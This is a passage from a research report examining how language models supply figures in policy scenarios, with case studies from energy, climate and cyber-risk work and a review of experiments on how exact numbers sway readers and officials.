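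The institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on as often as they like to see how the outcomes vary and what the change caused. They could then check a model's conditional and causal forecasts against true answers. It is unclear whether a model's errors in a game resemble its errors about a real economy, and Alexander expects only preliminary evidence from the game.

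## How models have put numbers into policy scenarios

Researchers have used language models both to write policy scenarios and to supply estimates for them. Several of their studies include enough detail to trace where the figures came from, but few of these test whether the evidence supports the figures.

The most complete example concerns Germany's energy transition up to 2050. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, plays every expert and stakeholder in an exercise that would normally take several workshops. The process starts with a broad question about which futures are plausible and ends with a table of inputs for energy models, including the carbon price, emissions and the cost of capital. People can intervene at any stage, but nobody did in the published run.

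### Fifteen factors and 10,000 pathways

The first stage uses cross-impact balance analysis, an established method for finding developments that are consistent with one another. Gemini, playing five experts in fields such as regulation and infrastructure, chose 15 factors, among them the strictness of climate policy, the role of hydrogen and the spread of renewable energy. It gave each factor three possible states, such as Low, Medium and High, which makes about 14.3 million combinations.

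Gemini then scored how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of another, from −3 to +3. Fifteen factors form 210 ordered pairs with nine scores each, so the table has 1,890 scores. To test a combination, a program adds up the scores that each state of a factor receives from the other 14 factors. The combination is consistent if every factor is in its highest-scoring state. This invented example shows the sum for one factor, the decarbonisation outcome, with only three others influencing it.

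| Influence | Net-zero aligned | Medium emissions | High emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables deployment is high | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| Grid development is strong | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| Public acceptance is low | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | +3 | +2 | −4 |

Net zero wins by only one point, so medium emissions would have won if Gemini had scored the grid's support for net zero at 0 instead of +2. Nobody can measure such scores, and human experts also supply them by judgement in a conventional exercise. But human experts have different knowledge and careers, whereas one model wrote the views of all five simulated experts. Agreement among the simulated experts is therefore weak evidence that a score is right.

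Ross and Ross allowed for errors in the scores. Gemini gave each score a confidence code from 1 to 5, and the program converted the code into a standard deviation, a measure of spread. The standard deviation ranged from 0.2 for the highest confidence to 1.5 for the lowest, and grew by half between 2025 and 2050. The program then simulated 10,000 pathways in five-year steps, drawing new scores around Gemini's originals for each pathway and adding random shocks to the scores and the totals. A few factors, including policy strictness and public acceptance, could also change state by chance, with probabilities that Gemini had set.

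The published charts show what share of the pathways is in a given state in each period, with a band around it. The bands are Wilson intervals, which measure how much a percentage could vary because someone counted a limited number of cases. If 60% of 10,000 runs end in net zero, the margin at the usual 95% level is approximately

*1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0096*

or about one percentage point either way. (The exact Wilson formula gives almost the same answer here.) A million runs would reduce the margin to a tenth of a point without adding any knowledge about Germany. The margin covers only how far the share might move if the program simulated another 10,000 pathways from the same scores, codes and rules.

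A reader could easily mistake a band of 59% to 61% for the uncertainty about Germany's actual transition. If Gemini or another model filled in the 1,890 scores again, the share might come out at 40%, far outside that band. Ross and Ross designed the process to be easy to repeat, and they suggest that different models could play the experts. A team could therefore run the whole workshop 20 times and report the spread of the 20 shares. That spread would be a much better guide to the uncertainty, although it would not reveal any error that all the models shared.

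*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* uses the term "physics washing" for a similar danger in social simulation, where a rigorous simulated environment makes simulated people seem credible even though nobody has validated their behaviour. The review does not discuss scenario panels, but the concern seems to apply to them. Ten thousand runs and a statistical interval can make the shares look well founded, even though they depend on scores that a model wrote.

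### One pathway and its prices

The next stage reduced the 10,000 pathways to one. After a screening for implausible jumps and reversals, Gemini played the roles of ten stakeholders, such as industry, trade unions and civil society. It scored four candidate pathways on criteria such as feasibility and equity, weighted the scores differently for each stakeholder, and averaged the results. The instructions favoured pathways that reach net zero by 2050. The selected pathway is therefore a preferred future, not necessarily the most likely one, and its figures come from one of the 10,000 simulated runs.

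In that run, climate policy stays at Medium through 2040 and moves to High in 2045, and the carbon price rises with it. The date came from a random draw, though an official looking at the chart might wonder what happens in 2045 to push up the price. The timing of the fall in emissions is unclear, because emissions are flat through 2040 in one passage of the paper and stay at their medium level only until 2035 in another.

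To turn states into figures, Gemini played three modelling specialists. It chose which variables an energy model would need and drew up a table with a value for each variable in each state. Ross and Ross write the rule as

*x(t) = M(s(t))*

where *s(t)* is the state of the relevant factor in year *t*, *M* is the table, and *x(t)* is the resulting figure. Suppose the table puts the carbon price at €110 a tonne under Medium policy and €180 under High (both values are invented). The price is then €110 in every period up to 2040 and €180 in 2045. A modeller who needs a price for 2042 can interpolate between the two, as Ross and Ross allow, and a straight line gives €138. That looks like a calculated price, but it rests on two values that Gemini assigned and a date that came up at random.

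Ross and Ross smoothed the curves in their charts, which makes sudden steps look like gradual trends. They disclose this and warn that both the flat stretches and the jumps come from the method. The charts also show bands around prices and emissions. Gemini assigned the low and high values itself, so the bands are not Wilson intervals. Ross and Ross say the bands reflect deep uncertainty and that modellers can use them directly as inputs or bounds. They report no test of whether the bands are wide enough, and language models' ranges have usually been too narrow when researchers could check them.

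Whether the central figures are falsely precise depends on how people use them. An energy modeller can assume €180, as the Federal Reserve assumes its 10% unemployment peak. Emissions are different because they should be calculated from how much energy the country uses and where that energy comes from. A table that assigns emissions directly leaves out that calculation.

The figures in the table may also be inconsistent with each other. If final energy demand is 2,000 terawatt-hours and electricity supplies 60% of it, electricity demand must be 1,200 terawatt-hours. The workshop did not enforce such accounting identities, so the table could list 900. A simulated panel reviewed the figures for plausibility and might have noticed the error, but no rule required the figures to add up. Ross and Ross say that users can correct the table afterwards and that building the check into the workshop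 would be a useful extension.

They acknowledge many other limits, including that a consistent set of states can still make an incoherent story, that causal language in the story is interpretation, and that expert review would improve the results. They also recommend supplying baseline values when the figures are meant for a particular energy model. Their process produces two or three alternative pathways and up to four extreme cases for 2050, so users don't have to rely on one future.

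They also published the full transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words, or about 17 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. This is an improvement on conventional scenario teams, which often leave little record of how they turned a story into parameters. A reader can find the argument Gemini wrote for a value and challenge it, although that argument may not have produced the value.

### Stories from models and ratings from people

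Some researchers have had a model write the scenarios and people supply the numbers. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) did this with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They asked it for short stories set in the United States in 2029, each about one harm that generative AI could do through the media. GPT-4 then rewrote every story as if a transparency rule from the EU's AI Act were in force. The researchers kept 117 of the 150 pairs and had 234 people rate them for severity, plausibility, magnitude and the effect on vulnerable groups.

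The raters thought the rule would reduce harms to jobs and well-being but would do little for social cohesion or security. Their ratings measure how people reacted to the stories, but are much weaker evidence about the rule, because GPT-4's rewriting determined how well the rule worked in each story. A lower severity rating may mean only that the rewritten story had a milder ending.

An early trial in the same study also shows why counting a model's scenarios is a bad way to estimate probabilities. Barnett and colleagues asked for ten stories about well-being without naming a particular harm. Nine dealt with mental harm and none with physical harm, so treating the stories as a sample of possible futures would have put the chance of physical harm at zero.

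In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) divided the work in a similar way. GPT-4.1 mini played six characters, with attitudes to AI ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic, and worked out the possible consequences of four uses of AI, including a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative. The researchers repeated the exercise 30 times for each use. Domain experts then rated the likelihood and severity of the resulting risks on five-point scales, without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed them.

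The average likelihood rating ranged from 3.57 for the griefbot to 3.84 for an AI toy. Fröhling and colleagues describe these risks as at least "likely", but if 4 on the scale means "likely", both averages fall slightly short of it. The averages are also not probabilities, so an official who divided 3.57 by 5 and reported a 71% chance would be creating false precision.

The number of distinct risks levelled off after about 20 runs, but the list was still incomplete. Seven senior specialists who reviewed the risks for three of the uses added 19 more. They also set aside some of the model's risks, partly because they doubted that the technology would cause them. One questioned whether a collapse of social cohesion could be traced to griefbots.

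Experts who made their own lists found fewer risks, and fewer that would affect society as a whole, but evaluators judged those risks more likely. Fröhling and colleagues conclude that people should use models to widen the search, then judge the results themselves. Dividing the work this way at least keeps a model's unsupported probability out of the scenario at the start.

### Targets and scores from models

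A model can add figures even when its task is mainly to tell a story. In *AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa*, Badekale and Akinfaderin (2025) used Llama 3.2, a small model with three billion parameters, to answer 34 requests for climate-policy scenarios, with access to 94 documents from UN climate conferences. Some requests were for "measurable outcomes" or "projected long-term benefits", and follow-up prompts were for performance indicators and milestones. Such wording encourages a model to give figures without requiring it to explain their basis.

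The paper prints two sample answers, each with three scenarios. Apart from dates, their only quantity about the future is a target of generating 30% of electricity from renewable sources by 2030. One answer gives this as an example of a target that a country might set, which makes it a stipulation. The other states that the African Union has set the target. That looks like a background fact, but the story takes place in 2030, so a reader cannot tell whether the target is real or made up as part of the fiction.

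A reviewer rejected the second answer as unrealistic, mainly because its scenarios described failures rather than policies. The reviewer did not mention the 30% in the notes. Badekale and Akinfaderin scored answers for faithfulness to the UN documents, and an invented figure should lower that score. A human climate expert gave the accepted answers an average of 0.76 out of 1, while two other small language models gave them 0.97 and 0.85. None of the evaluators checked figures separately. A perfect score would show only that an answer agreed with the documents, and diplomatic texts can contain targets that nobody expects to meet.

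Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, asked GPT-4 to rate 13 local climate policies, such as green roofs and congestion charges, from 1 to 10 on 11 criteria. The researchers wanted a rough starting point for public discussion, but some scores included decimals. For example, "complete streets", a policy of designing roads for all users, received 9.75 for strengthening the community. A formula then combined each policy's scores into an overall result, given to three decimal places.

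The paper quotes GPT-4's replies about a ban on petrol-powered leaf blowers. The model suggested a score of "4 to 5" for reducing emissions, because leaf blowers are a minor source, but the table of scores lists 9. For adapting to climate change, the reply gives 6 and the table 5. The table may come from different replies, in which case GPT-4 can answer the same question with both "4 to 5" and 9, and the quarter-points elsewhere in the table are meaningless. Or someone may have copied the scores wrongly, which the extra digits did not prevent.

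The order of the policies held up better. Bina and colleagues compared GPT-4's ranking with one by members of their own research group, mostly students, who had studied the policies. The same four policies topped both rankings. Across the 11 policies that both covered, the rank correlation works out at about 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. The largest disagreement was over food rescue programmes, which came fifth in the human ranking and tenth in GPT-4's. The two rankings used somewhat different criteria and formulas, so the comparison is rough. It still supports using a model's scores to decide which policies to discuss first, a use that does not require a meaningful difference between 9.75 and 9.5.

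Agreement between repeated runs is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used GPT-4o mini as both the organiser and the panel in a Delphi study, a method in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see summaries of each other's replies. The simulated panel rated statements about the future of generative AI from 1 to 5, and the researchers ran the study three times to assess the uncertainty of the results. Three similar results would show that the model's answers are stable, but a model can repeat the same mistake. Lorenz and Fritz mention an earlier Delphi-style study that found a moderate correlation between a model's scenario ratings and people's, with a positive bias in the model's ratings.

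### Human and model estimates of cyber risk

The most informative comparison of human and model estimates comes from cybersecurity. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine scenarios, each about one kind of attack. They calculated the expected yearly loss by multiplying four factors:

*loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

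Nine human experts estimated how AI would change these factors in one scenario, a ransomware attack on small businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating five security experts, estimated the same factors for that scenario and the other eight, with one human expert checking for implausible values. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), another language model wrote the profiles of the simulated experts.

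Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. This fits results from forecasting tests, where models do well on the probability of an event and badly on large numbers.

Three of the four factors are quantities, and errors in them multiply. If Claude's estimate of each quantity were 70% below the experts', its total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3% of theirs. The actual gap was smaller than this worst case, but in places the human estimates of the increase in risk were more than ten times as high as Claude's. A policy team that checked only the probabilities would have found close agreement and missed the difference in the total.

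*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that workshop participants found it promising that simulated experts' estimates correlate highly with those of human experts. But a high correlation doesn't show that estimates are the right size. If a model's estimates were all exactly 70% too low, they would still correlate perfectly with the right answers. Such estimates could help a team decide which risk is largest, but not how much to spend on it.

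Claude's ranges were also narrower than the experts', and this can change the central result. Murray and colleagues used a distribution for quantities whose mean is

*(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6*

The table gives an invented example for the damage from one attack, in millions of dollars.

| Range | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide and skewed | 1 | 2 | 15 | 4 |
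| Narrow and symmetric | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The most likely value is the same in both rows, but leaving out the rare, very expensive attacks halves the expected damage. Something similar happened in the study, where the results for two of the nine scenarios implied that current AI reduces the risk of an attack. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's reasoning that today's tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to Claude often replacing wide, skewed ranges with narrower, more symmetric ones. Overprecision can therefore distort the main estimate as well as the range around it.

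This does not prove that the human experts were right, since nobody knows the true values. The experts disagreed most about the quantities, and one gave a figure three times lower than the baseline it was supposed to start from. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for now. They published them so that other experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is hard to do with words such as "high risk". That is a good reason to put exact figures in a technical report alongside the formula and the ranges, but not to copy the final loss alone into a policy scenario.

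### How to count unwarranted figures

None of these studies counts how many of the figures in a model's scenarios lack support. They show several ways in which such figures can arise, but they do not show how common they are, or whether models produce more of them than human writers. Researchers could measure this without any new technology:

1. Collect realistic requests from policy teams in several fields, such as energy, employment and health. Write one version of each that asks for figures and one that does not mention them.
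2. Give the requests to several current models, with and without access to search and calculation, and repeat each one about ten times.
3. Collect scenarios on the same subjects that people wrote without AI, and remove anything that reveals who wrote each text.
4. List every figure except simple dates, and classify it as stipulated, derived or background.
5. For each background figure, look for a source that supports it. For each derived figure, look for a calculation, and ask specialists for a 90% range for the quantity under the scenario's assumptions.
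6. Compare each range with the one implied by the figure's last digit, unless the text already states an adequate range.

The specialists should give their ranges before they see the model's figure, which could anchor their estimates. The table applies the last two steps to the invented automation scenario, using invented ranges.

| Figure | Width of implied range | Specialists' 90% range | Ratio of widths |
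|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3% unemployment | 0.1 points | 4% to 12% | 80 |
| €94.60 per megawatt-hour | €0.01 | €60 to €140 | 8,000 |
| 412,000 people retraining | 1,000 | 150,000 to 700,000 | 550 |

No single ratio separates acceptable figures from falsely precise ones, so the researchers should report how many figures have ratios above 5, 10 and 100. The price has by far the highest ratio, but people often write prices to the cent out of habit, so the researchers should also report each kind of quantity separately.

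The study would not need to be very large. If about 30% of figures lacked support, a random sample of 323 would estimate that share to within five percentage points. But figures from the same scenario tend to be similar, so each adds less information than an independent one would. With eight figures per scenario and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the sample would need to be 2.4 times as large, or about 775 figures from 97 scenarios. The researchers would need a sample of that size for each model and each type of request they wanted to compare.

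Classifying the figures would probably be harder than collecting them. When three members of Fröhling's team sorted consequences into risks, benefits and unclear cases, their agreement was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Deciding whether a figure is an assumption or a result is probably harder, as the African Union's supposed target shows. Two people should therefore classify every figure independently, and the study should publish how often they disagreed.

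Specialists will also disagree about the ranges, especially under deep uncertainty. The researchers could keep every specialist's range and count a figure as falsely precise only if it is more precise than any of the ranges justifies. This would probably undercount falsely precise figures, but critics could not blame the result on one unusually cautious specialist.

Repeating the requests would be a cheaper test that needs no specialists, since digits that change from run to run under the same assumptions carry no information. However, a figure that stays the same can still be unwarranted. Badekale and Akinfaderin set their model to produce the most probable wording every time, so it would probably have repeated its 30% target whether or not the target had any basis.

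A small pilot could start with the transcripts and results that Ross and Ross have made public. Two people could trace every price and emissions figure to its first appearance and record whether Gemini cited a source for it, calculated it or simply proposed it.

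## How readers respond to exact numbers

An unsupported figure does harm only if it influences someone. Most experiments on how exact figures influence people have tested students, online volunteers or members of the public, using figures from other people or conventional statistical models. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how officials respond to a scenario written by a language model.

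### Why detail suggests knowledge

In conversation, people expect one another to give as much detail as is useful and well founded, and no more. The philosopher Paul Grice described these expectations in 1975 as maxims of conversation. *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013) illustrates them with a marathon. One person reports the winner's time as 2 hours 48 minutes, and another as 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds. In a pilot study, 82% of 45 people thought the second report was more likely to mean that the runner-up had finished close behind. People assume that a speaker would mention fractions of a second only if they mattered, so they infer a close finish even though the winner's time contains no information about the runner-up.

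Readers also take detail as a sign of confidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments that Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer ran in 2014 to test this. In the first, people judged how confident others had been when answering geography questions, and rated those who gave more digits, such as 20.85 miles instead of 21, as more confident. The second was a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*, with 163 players according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more trust from clients*. The players saw price guesses from audience members, some round ($60) and some not ($63), and chose whose advice to take in later rounds. They preferred people whose guesses were more precise.

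That preference makes sense if precise people usually know more. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, found that they do, but only slightly. They showed 40 people 40 facts with four-digit answers, none ending in zero, and then asked about 20 of them. About half of the replies ended in a zero, so many people were evidently rounding when they were unsure. The correlation between precision and accuracy, calculated separately for each person, averaged 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.27, so precision predicted accuracy almost as well as stated confidence did.

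Seven of the 40 people never rounded. Their answers were off by 23.3% on average, compared with 12.6% for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues think these people typed meaningless final digits when they did not know the real ones. Seven people are too few for a reliable comparison, but their answers illustrate how the cue fails when someone gives exact figures regardless of what they know.

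A language model can do the same. A person usually has to remember, measure or calculate something to produce an exact figure, and may be embarrassed if it turns out to be wrong. For a model, "7.3%" is as easy to write as "about 7%". Suppose a human adviser knows the answer half the time, and gives an exact figure in 80% of the cases where they know it and 10% of the cases where they don't. If the adviser gives an exact figure, the chance that they know the answer is

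*(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 89%*

If a model has the information to answer half the questions it is asked but always gives an exact figure, there is a 50% chance that any given figure is based on that information. A reader who judges the figure as if a person had given it would put the chance at 89%.

### Precise anchors

Exact numbers also make stronger anchors. In a typical anchoring experiment, people first say whether a quantity is above or below some number and then estimate it. In *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008), Janiszewski and Uy reported five studies in which people's estimates stayed closer to a precise anchor than to a rounded one.

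They thought that a precise number makes people use a finer mental scale. Someone who starts from a car price of $28,000 might adjust it in steps of $1,000, while someone who starts from $27,750 might use steps of $250, so the same number of steps moves the second person's estimate a quarter as far. FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat one of the five studies, and that attempt confirmed the main result.

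Zhang and Schwarz suspected that conversational expectations mattered more than the mental scale. They asked 112 people online to guess what shops had paid for a DVD drive that was selling for either $30 or $29.75. Half learned that this was the price at a major retailer. The others watched a computer program supposedly calculate the average price at three shops they had picked. The table shows how far below the selling price their guesses were.

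| Source of the price | $30 | $29.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $8.20 below | $4.70 below |
| Computer program | $7.60 below | $8.10 below |

When the price came from the retailer, people stayed $3.50 closer to the precise number than to the round one, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations, which is large by psychologists' usual convention. When the price came from the program, precision made no detectable difference, although a finer mental scale should have worked the same way for both sources.

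Precision also made no detectable difference when it was irrelevant to the question. Zhang and Schwarz told people that the basketball player ranked fifth for shooting accuracy scored with either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. Those who saw 50.2% estimated an average of 47.3% for the eighth-ranked player, compared with 41.0% for those who saw 50%. For the 108th-ranked player, the extra decimal had no detectable effect. But in a follow-up, people who saw either figure gave that player much lower estimates than people who saw neither, so the number still influenced them.

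A language model's decimals may still mislead readers, even though a computer wrote them. The program in the experiment displayed the result of a calculation, whereas a chatbot writes sentences much as a person would, and readers may assume that it chose its level of detail deliberately. If an official copies the 7.3% into a briefing, the briefing's readers also get the number from a person. The experiment had fewer than 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect.

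There is much more evidence for anchoring in general. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 results and found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. The effect remained large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. However, about 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular situation.

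The effect was smaller or absent in several conditions:

- People merely happened to see the number and did not have to compare it with anything.
- The number measured a different kind of quantity from the one they were estimating.
- The number was random.
- People had an incentive to be accurate, or the researchers took steps to reduce the bias.

Anchors have less effect when they are random or about a different quantity, but neither is true of a scenario's unemployment figure. The figure may still influence officials less than an anchor does in a typical experiment, because they do not usually have to say whether unemployment will be above or below 7.3%.

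### Reasonable and unreasonable influence

In the best-known anchoring experiment, people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations after a wheel of fortune had produced a number. The wheel knew nothing about the UN, so any influence it had was irrational. An official who expects unemployment of 5% and then sees a well-founded forecast of 7.3% should move towards it. If both estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors, the share of the distance to move is

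*r² / (r² + f²)*

where *r* is the standard deviation of the reader's own estimate and *f* is that of the forecast. Suppose the reader's is 1 percentage point. If the evidence behind the forecast supports only a 90% range 8 points wide, *f* is about 2.4 points. The reader should then move 15% of the way, to 5.3%. A reader who believes that the forecast is correct to the nearest tenth of a point should move practically all the way, to 7.3%. If the figure has no evidence behind it, the reader should not move at all.

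False precision can mislead a reader who has no anchoring bias and reasons correctly from what the digits imply. Warning that reader about cognitive biases would not help much, because they lack information about how uncertain the figure is.

Many experiments cannot fully separate the two kinds of influence, because participants may reasonably treat an anchor as a hint. *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one of four explanations for anchoring. In its experiment, one group judged whether the average price of a certain hotel room in Rome was above or below $134, and another group did the same for $546. People then either estimated the average or described how the prices were distributed, which also implies an average. The gap between the two groups' averages was 2.4 times as large when people gave a single number as when they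 described the distribution.

Asking people for a distribution of hotel prices did not remove the problem. Those who saw either anchor described a narrower spread of prices than those who saw none. The spread partly reflected how much hotel prices vary, so it did not measure uncertainty alone, but the result suggests that an exact figure could also make readers consider fewer possibilities. A policy team could guard against this by writing down its own range before reading the model's draft.

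### When precision backfires

Experts sometimes notice that a number is too exact. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) reports five experiments with 1,320 experts and amateurs. In the first, German estate agents and amateurs from other professions saw the same house with asking prices that ranged from a round €980,000 to figures such as €978,781.63. Each extra digit raised the most the amateurs would pay by about €30,000. On the fitted curve, the agents' limit rose from about €641,000 for a two-digit price to €724,000 for a five-digit one, then fell to €616,000 for an eight-digit one. The agents seemed to think a seller who asked for an extremely exact price was less competent.

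The same thing happened when the prices had no cents. Estate agents would pay up to €22.0 million on average for a chemical plant priced at €25,750,000, but only €19.9 million when the price was €25,748,637.

In another experiment, a brief explanation made experts more receptive to a very exact price. Car salespeople were willing to pay at most €23,931 on average for a used car when its price was moderately precise, such as €27,830, but €20,929 when it was as exact as €27,837.63. A third group saw an equally exact price with a statement that the seller had adjusted an expert's appraisal for inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use. Their limit averaged €23,350, although the statement did not show how these factors produced the last few digits. A language model can write a similar explanation for any figure, so a plausible paragraph of reasoning may overcome an expert's initial doubts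 about a scenario.

Buyers also have more reason than readers of a scenario to be suspicious of an exact number, because a seller wants a high price. What counts as too exact depends on the field. Statistical offices routinely publish unemployment to a tenth of a percentage point, so an economist might find nothing odd about a 7.3% forecast for 2031.

Numbers do not always make an adviser more credible than words. In two experiments with 859 people, a fictional financial adviser described a stock as "unlikely" to rise substantially or gave it about a 20% or 25% chance. If the stock then rose, participants found the adviser who had used a number more credible. If it fell, they preferred the adviser who had said "unlikely". When the adviser forecast a rise, with "likely" or a chance of 70% or 75%, the choice between words and numbers made no difference. The probable reason is that "unlikely"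 sounds like advice not to buy, so an adviser who says it gets more credit when right and more blame when wrong. These experiments concerned the probability of an event and did not compare rounded figures with exact ones.

### What honesty costs

Experts often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, by van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, a second also saw a numerical range, and a third saw the estimate with a vague caveat that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives each group's average trust ratings, with higher numbers meaning more trust.

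| | Estimate only | With a range | With a vague caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the source | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Neither of the small differences between the first two columns was statistically significant. Across the first four experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. A vague caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21.

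The wording of the uncertainty affected readers' trust. In the third experiment, a news story reported that UK unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not detectably reduce trust in the figure, but writing "±99,000" did, as did giving the range without the central estimate. The word "estimated" had no effect on trust, probably because it did not make readers think the number was less certain. In the fourth experiment, which used immigration statistics, people's views on immigration did not change how they responded to the uncertainty.

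In the second experiment, the size of the stated uncertainty had no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. The experiment used ranges of three widths, the widest four times as wide as the narrowest, and vague caveats of three matching strengths. Without any context, people may not have known whether a range of 142,000 unemployed people was wide or narrow. Readers of a scenario may likewise fail to notice that a language model's range is much too narrow.

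The last experiment took place on the live *BBC News* website in October 2019. Readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or the same estimate followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, the range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, by 0.19 standard deviations. It had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers already had a high opinion of the statisticians, so the result may not apply to a source that people distrust.

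In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) later repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They told participants that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. On a seven-point scale, adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points, while a vague caveat lowered it by 0.26. The caveat also lowered trust in the people who had produced the number by 0.12 points, but the range had no detectable effect on that trust. All these effects are small, and it took a very large sample to detect some of them.

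Kerr and colleagues' second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, is closer to scenario writing because some participants read a projection. The projection was about 591 deaths a day over the coming week, and some participants also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not detectably lower trust in the number or the source, whether the figure described the past week or the coming one. A vague caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.25 standard deviations but did not affect trust in the source. However, a projection for next week is very different from a scenario set in 2031. Kerr and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally.

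Some loss of trust in a number is appropriate. A reader who thought the 17% was exact should trust it less after learning that the true share could be 10% or 34%. It would be worse if people then stopped using the estimate, but experiments on advice suggest that they don't.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 experiments with 17,615 people. Participants earned money for accurate predictions, mostly about sports. After making a prediction, they saw an adviser's prediction, and in most of the experiments they chose which of the two to submit. For example, a statistical model might predict that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Some participants also learned that the model gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In the sports experiments, adding such a range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to use the advice. The effect was in the same direction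 in 11 of the 12 experiments, though it was not always statistically significant.

This fits their earlier work, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, which covered 11 studies with 4,806 people. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave ranges or numerical probabilities.

Ranges can also make bad advice more persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons gave some participants predictions deliberately made worse by adding or subtracting a random amount, and found no sign that the effect of a range depended on the quality of the advice. If a policy team adds an untested range of "7.1% to 7.5%" to the model's 7.3%, officials may become more willing to rely on the figure, even though the team has no new evidence for it.

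## How officials respond to estimates, including those from an AI

Officials work with estimates every day, so they might treat an exact figure more carefully than students or online volunteers do. Researchers have tested military officers, civil servants and elected politicians, but with estimates from people. The closest experiments with estimates from an AI used members of the public.

### Reading a probability

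In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone" using percentages to express likelihood. The usual fear is that a percentage makes a subjective judgement look scientific, which encourages leaders to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) with 407 national security officials attending two advanced military courses in the United States. Most were officers around the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

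One group of 208 officials read three invented cases: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Each case had a hopeful, a middle and a gloomy version. In the middle version of the rescue, the Islamic State group was holding three American aid workers, and analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were in a certain compound in Syria. If so, it was "very likely" that special forces could bring them out alive, with an "even chance" that soldiers would be wounded or killed. Half the officials read these words, while the others read 65%, 80% and 50%. Both texts stressed that the judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information.

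Participants then rated their support for the action, and for waiting until they knew more, on seven-point scales. A second group of 199 officials saw only the middle version of the rescue, and 1,458 Americans took the full survey online. The table shows how much support for acting changed when numbers replaced words.

| Participants | Hostage rescue, middle version | All cases and versions |
|---|---|---|
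| 208 officials | −0.92 | −0.10 |
| 199 other officials | −0.81 | not tested |
| 1,458 members of the public | −0.98 | −0.45 |

All these changes except the −0.10 are statistically significant. Numbers therefore did not increase support for acting, even in the hopeful versions. But the evidence that numbers made officials more cautious comes from a single case, because their average support for the drone strike and the aid plan hardly changed. In the second group, support for waiting also rose, from 3.14 to 4.11.

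Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers had this effect. Numbers may have helped readers work out the overall chance of success, which is hard to do with words. A 65% chance of finding the hostages there, multiplied by an 80% chance of getting them out, gives a 52% chance of success. Few people would guess from "likely" and "very likely" that the mission had only about an even chance of succeeding.

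If that explanation is right, the result is little reassurance about a figure such as 7.3% unemployment. Readers can work out the chance of failure from a probability of success, but they can't tell from an exact unemployment rate how likely it is to be wrong. The experiment also compared words with percentages rounded to the nearest five, so it cannot show whether officials would react differently to 65% and 64.7%.

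### Supplying a probability

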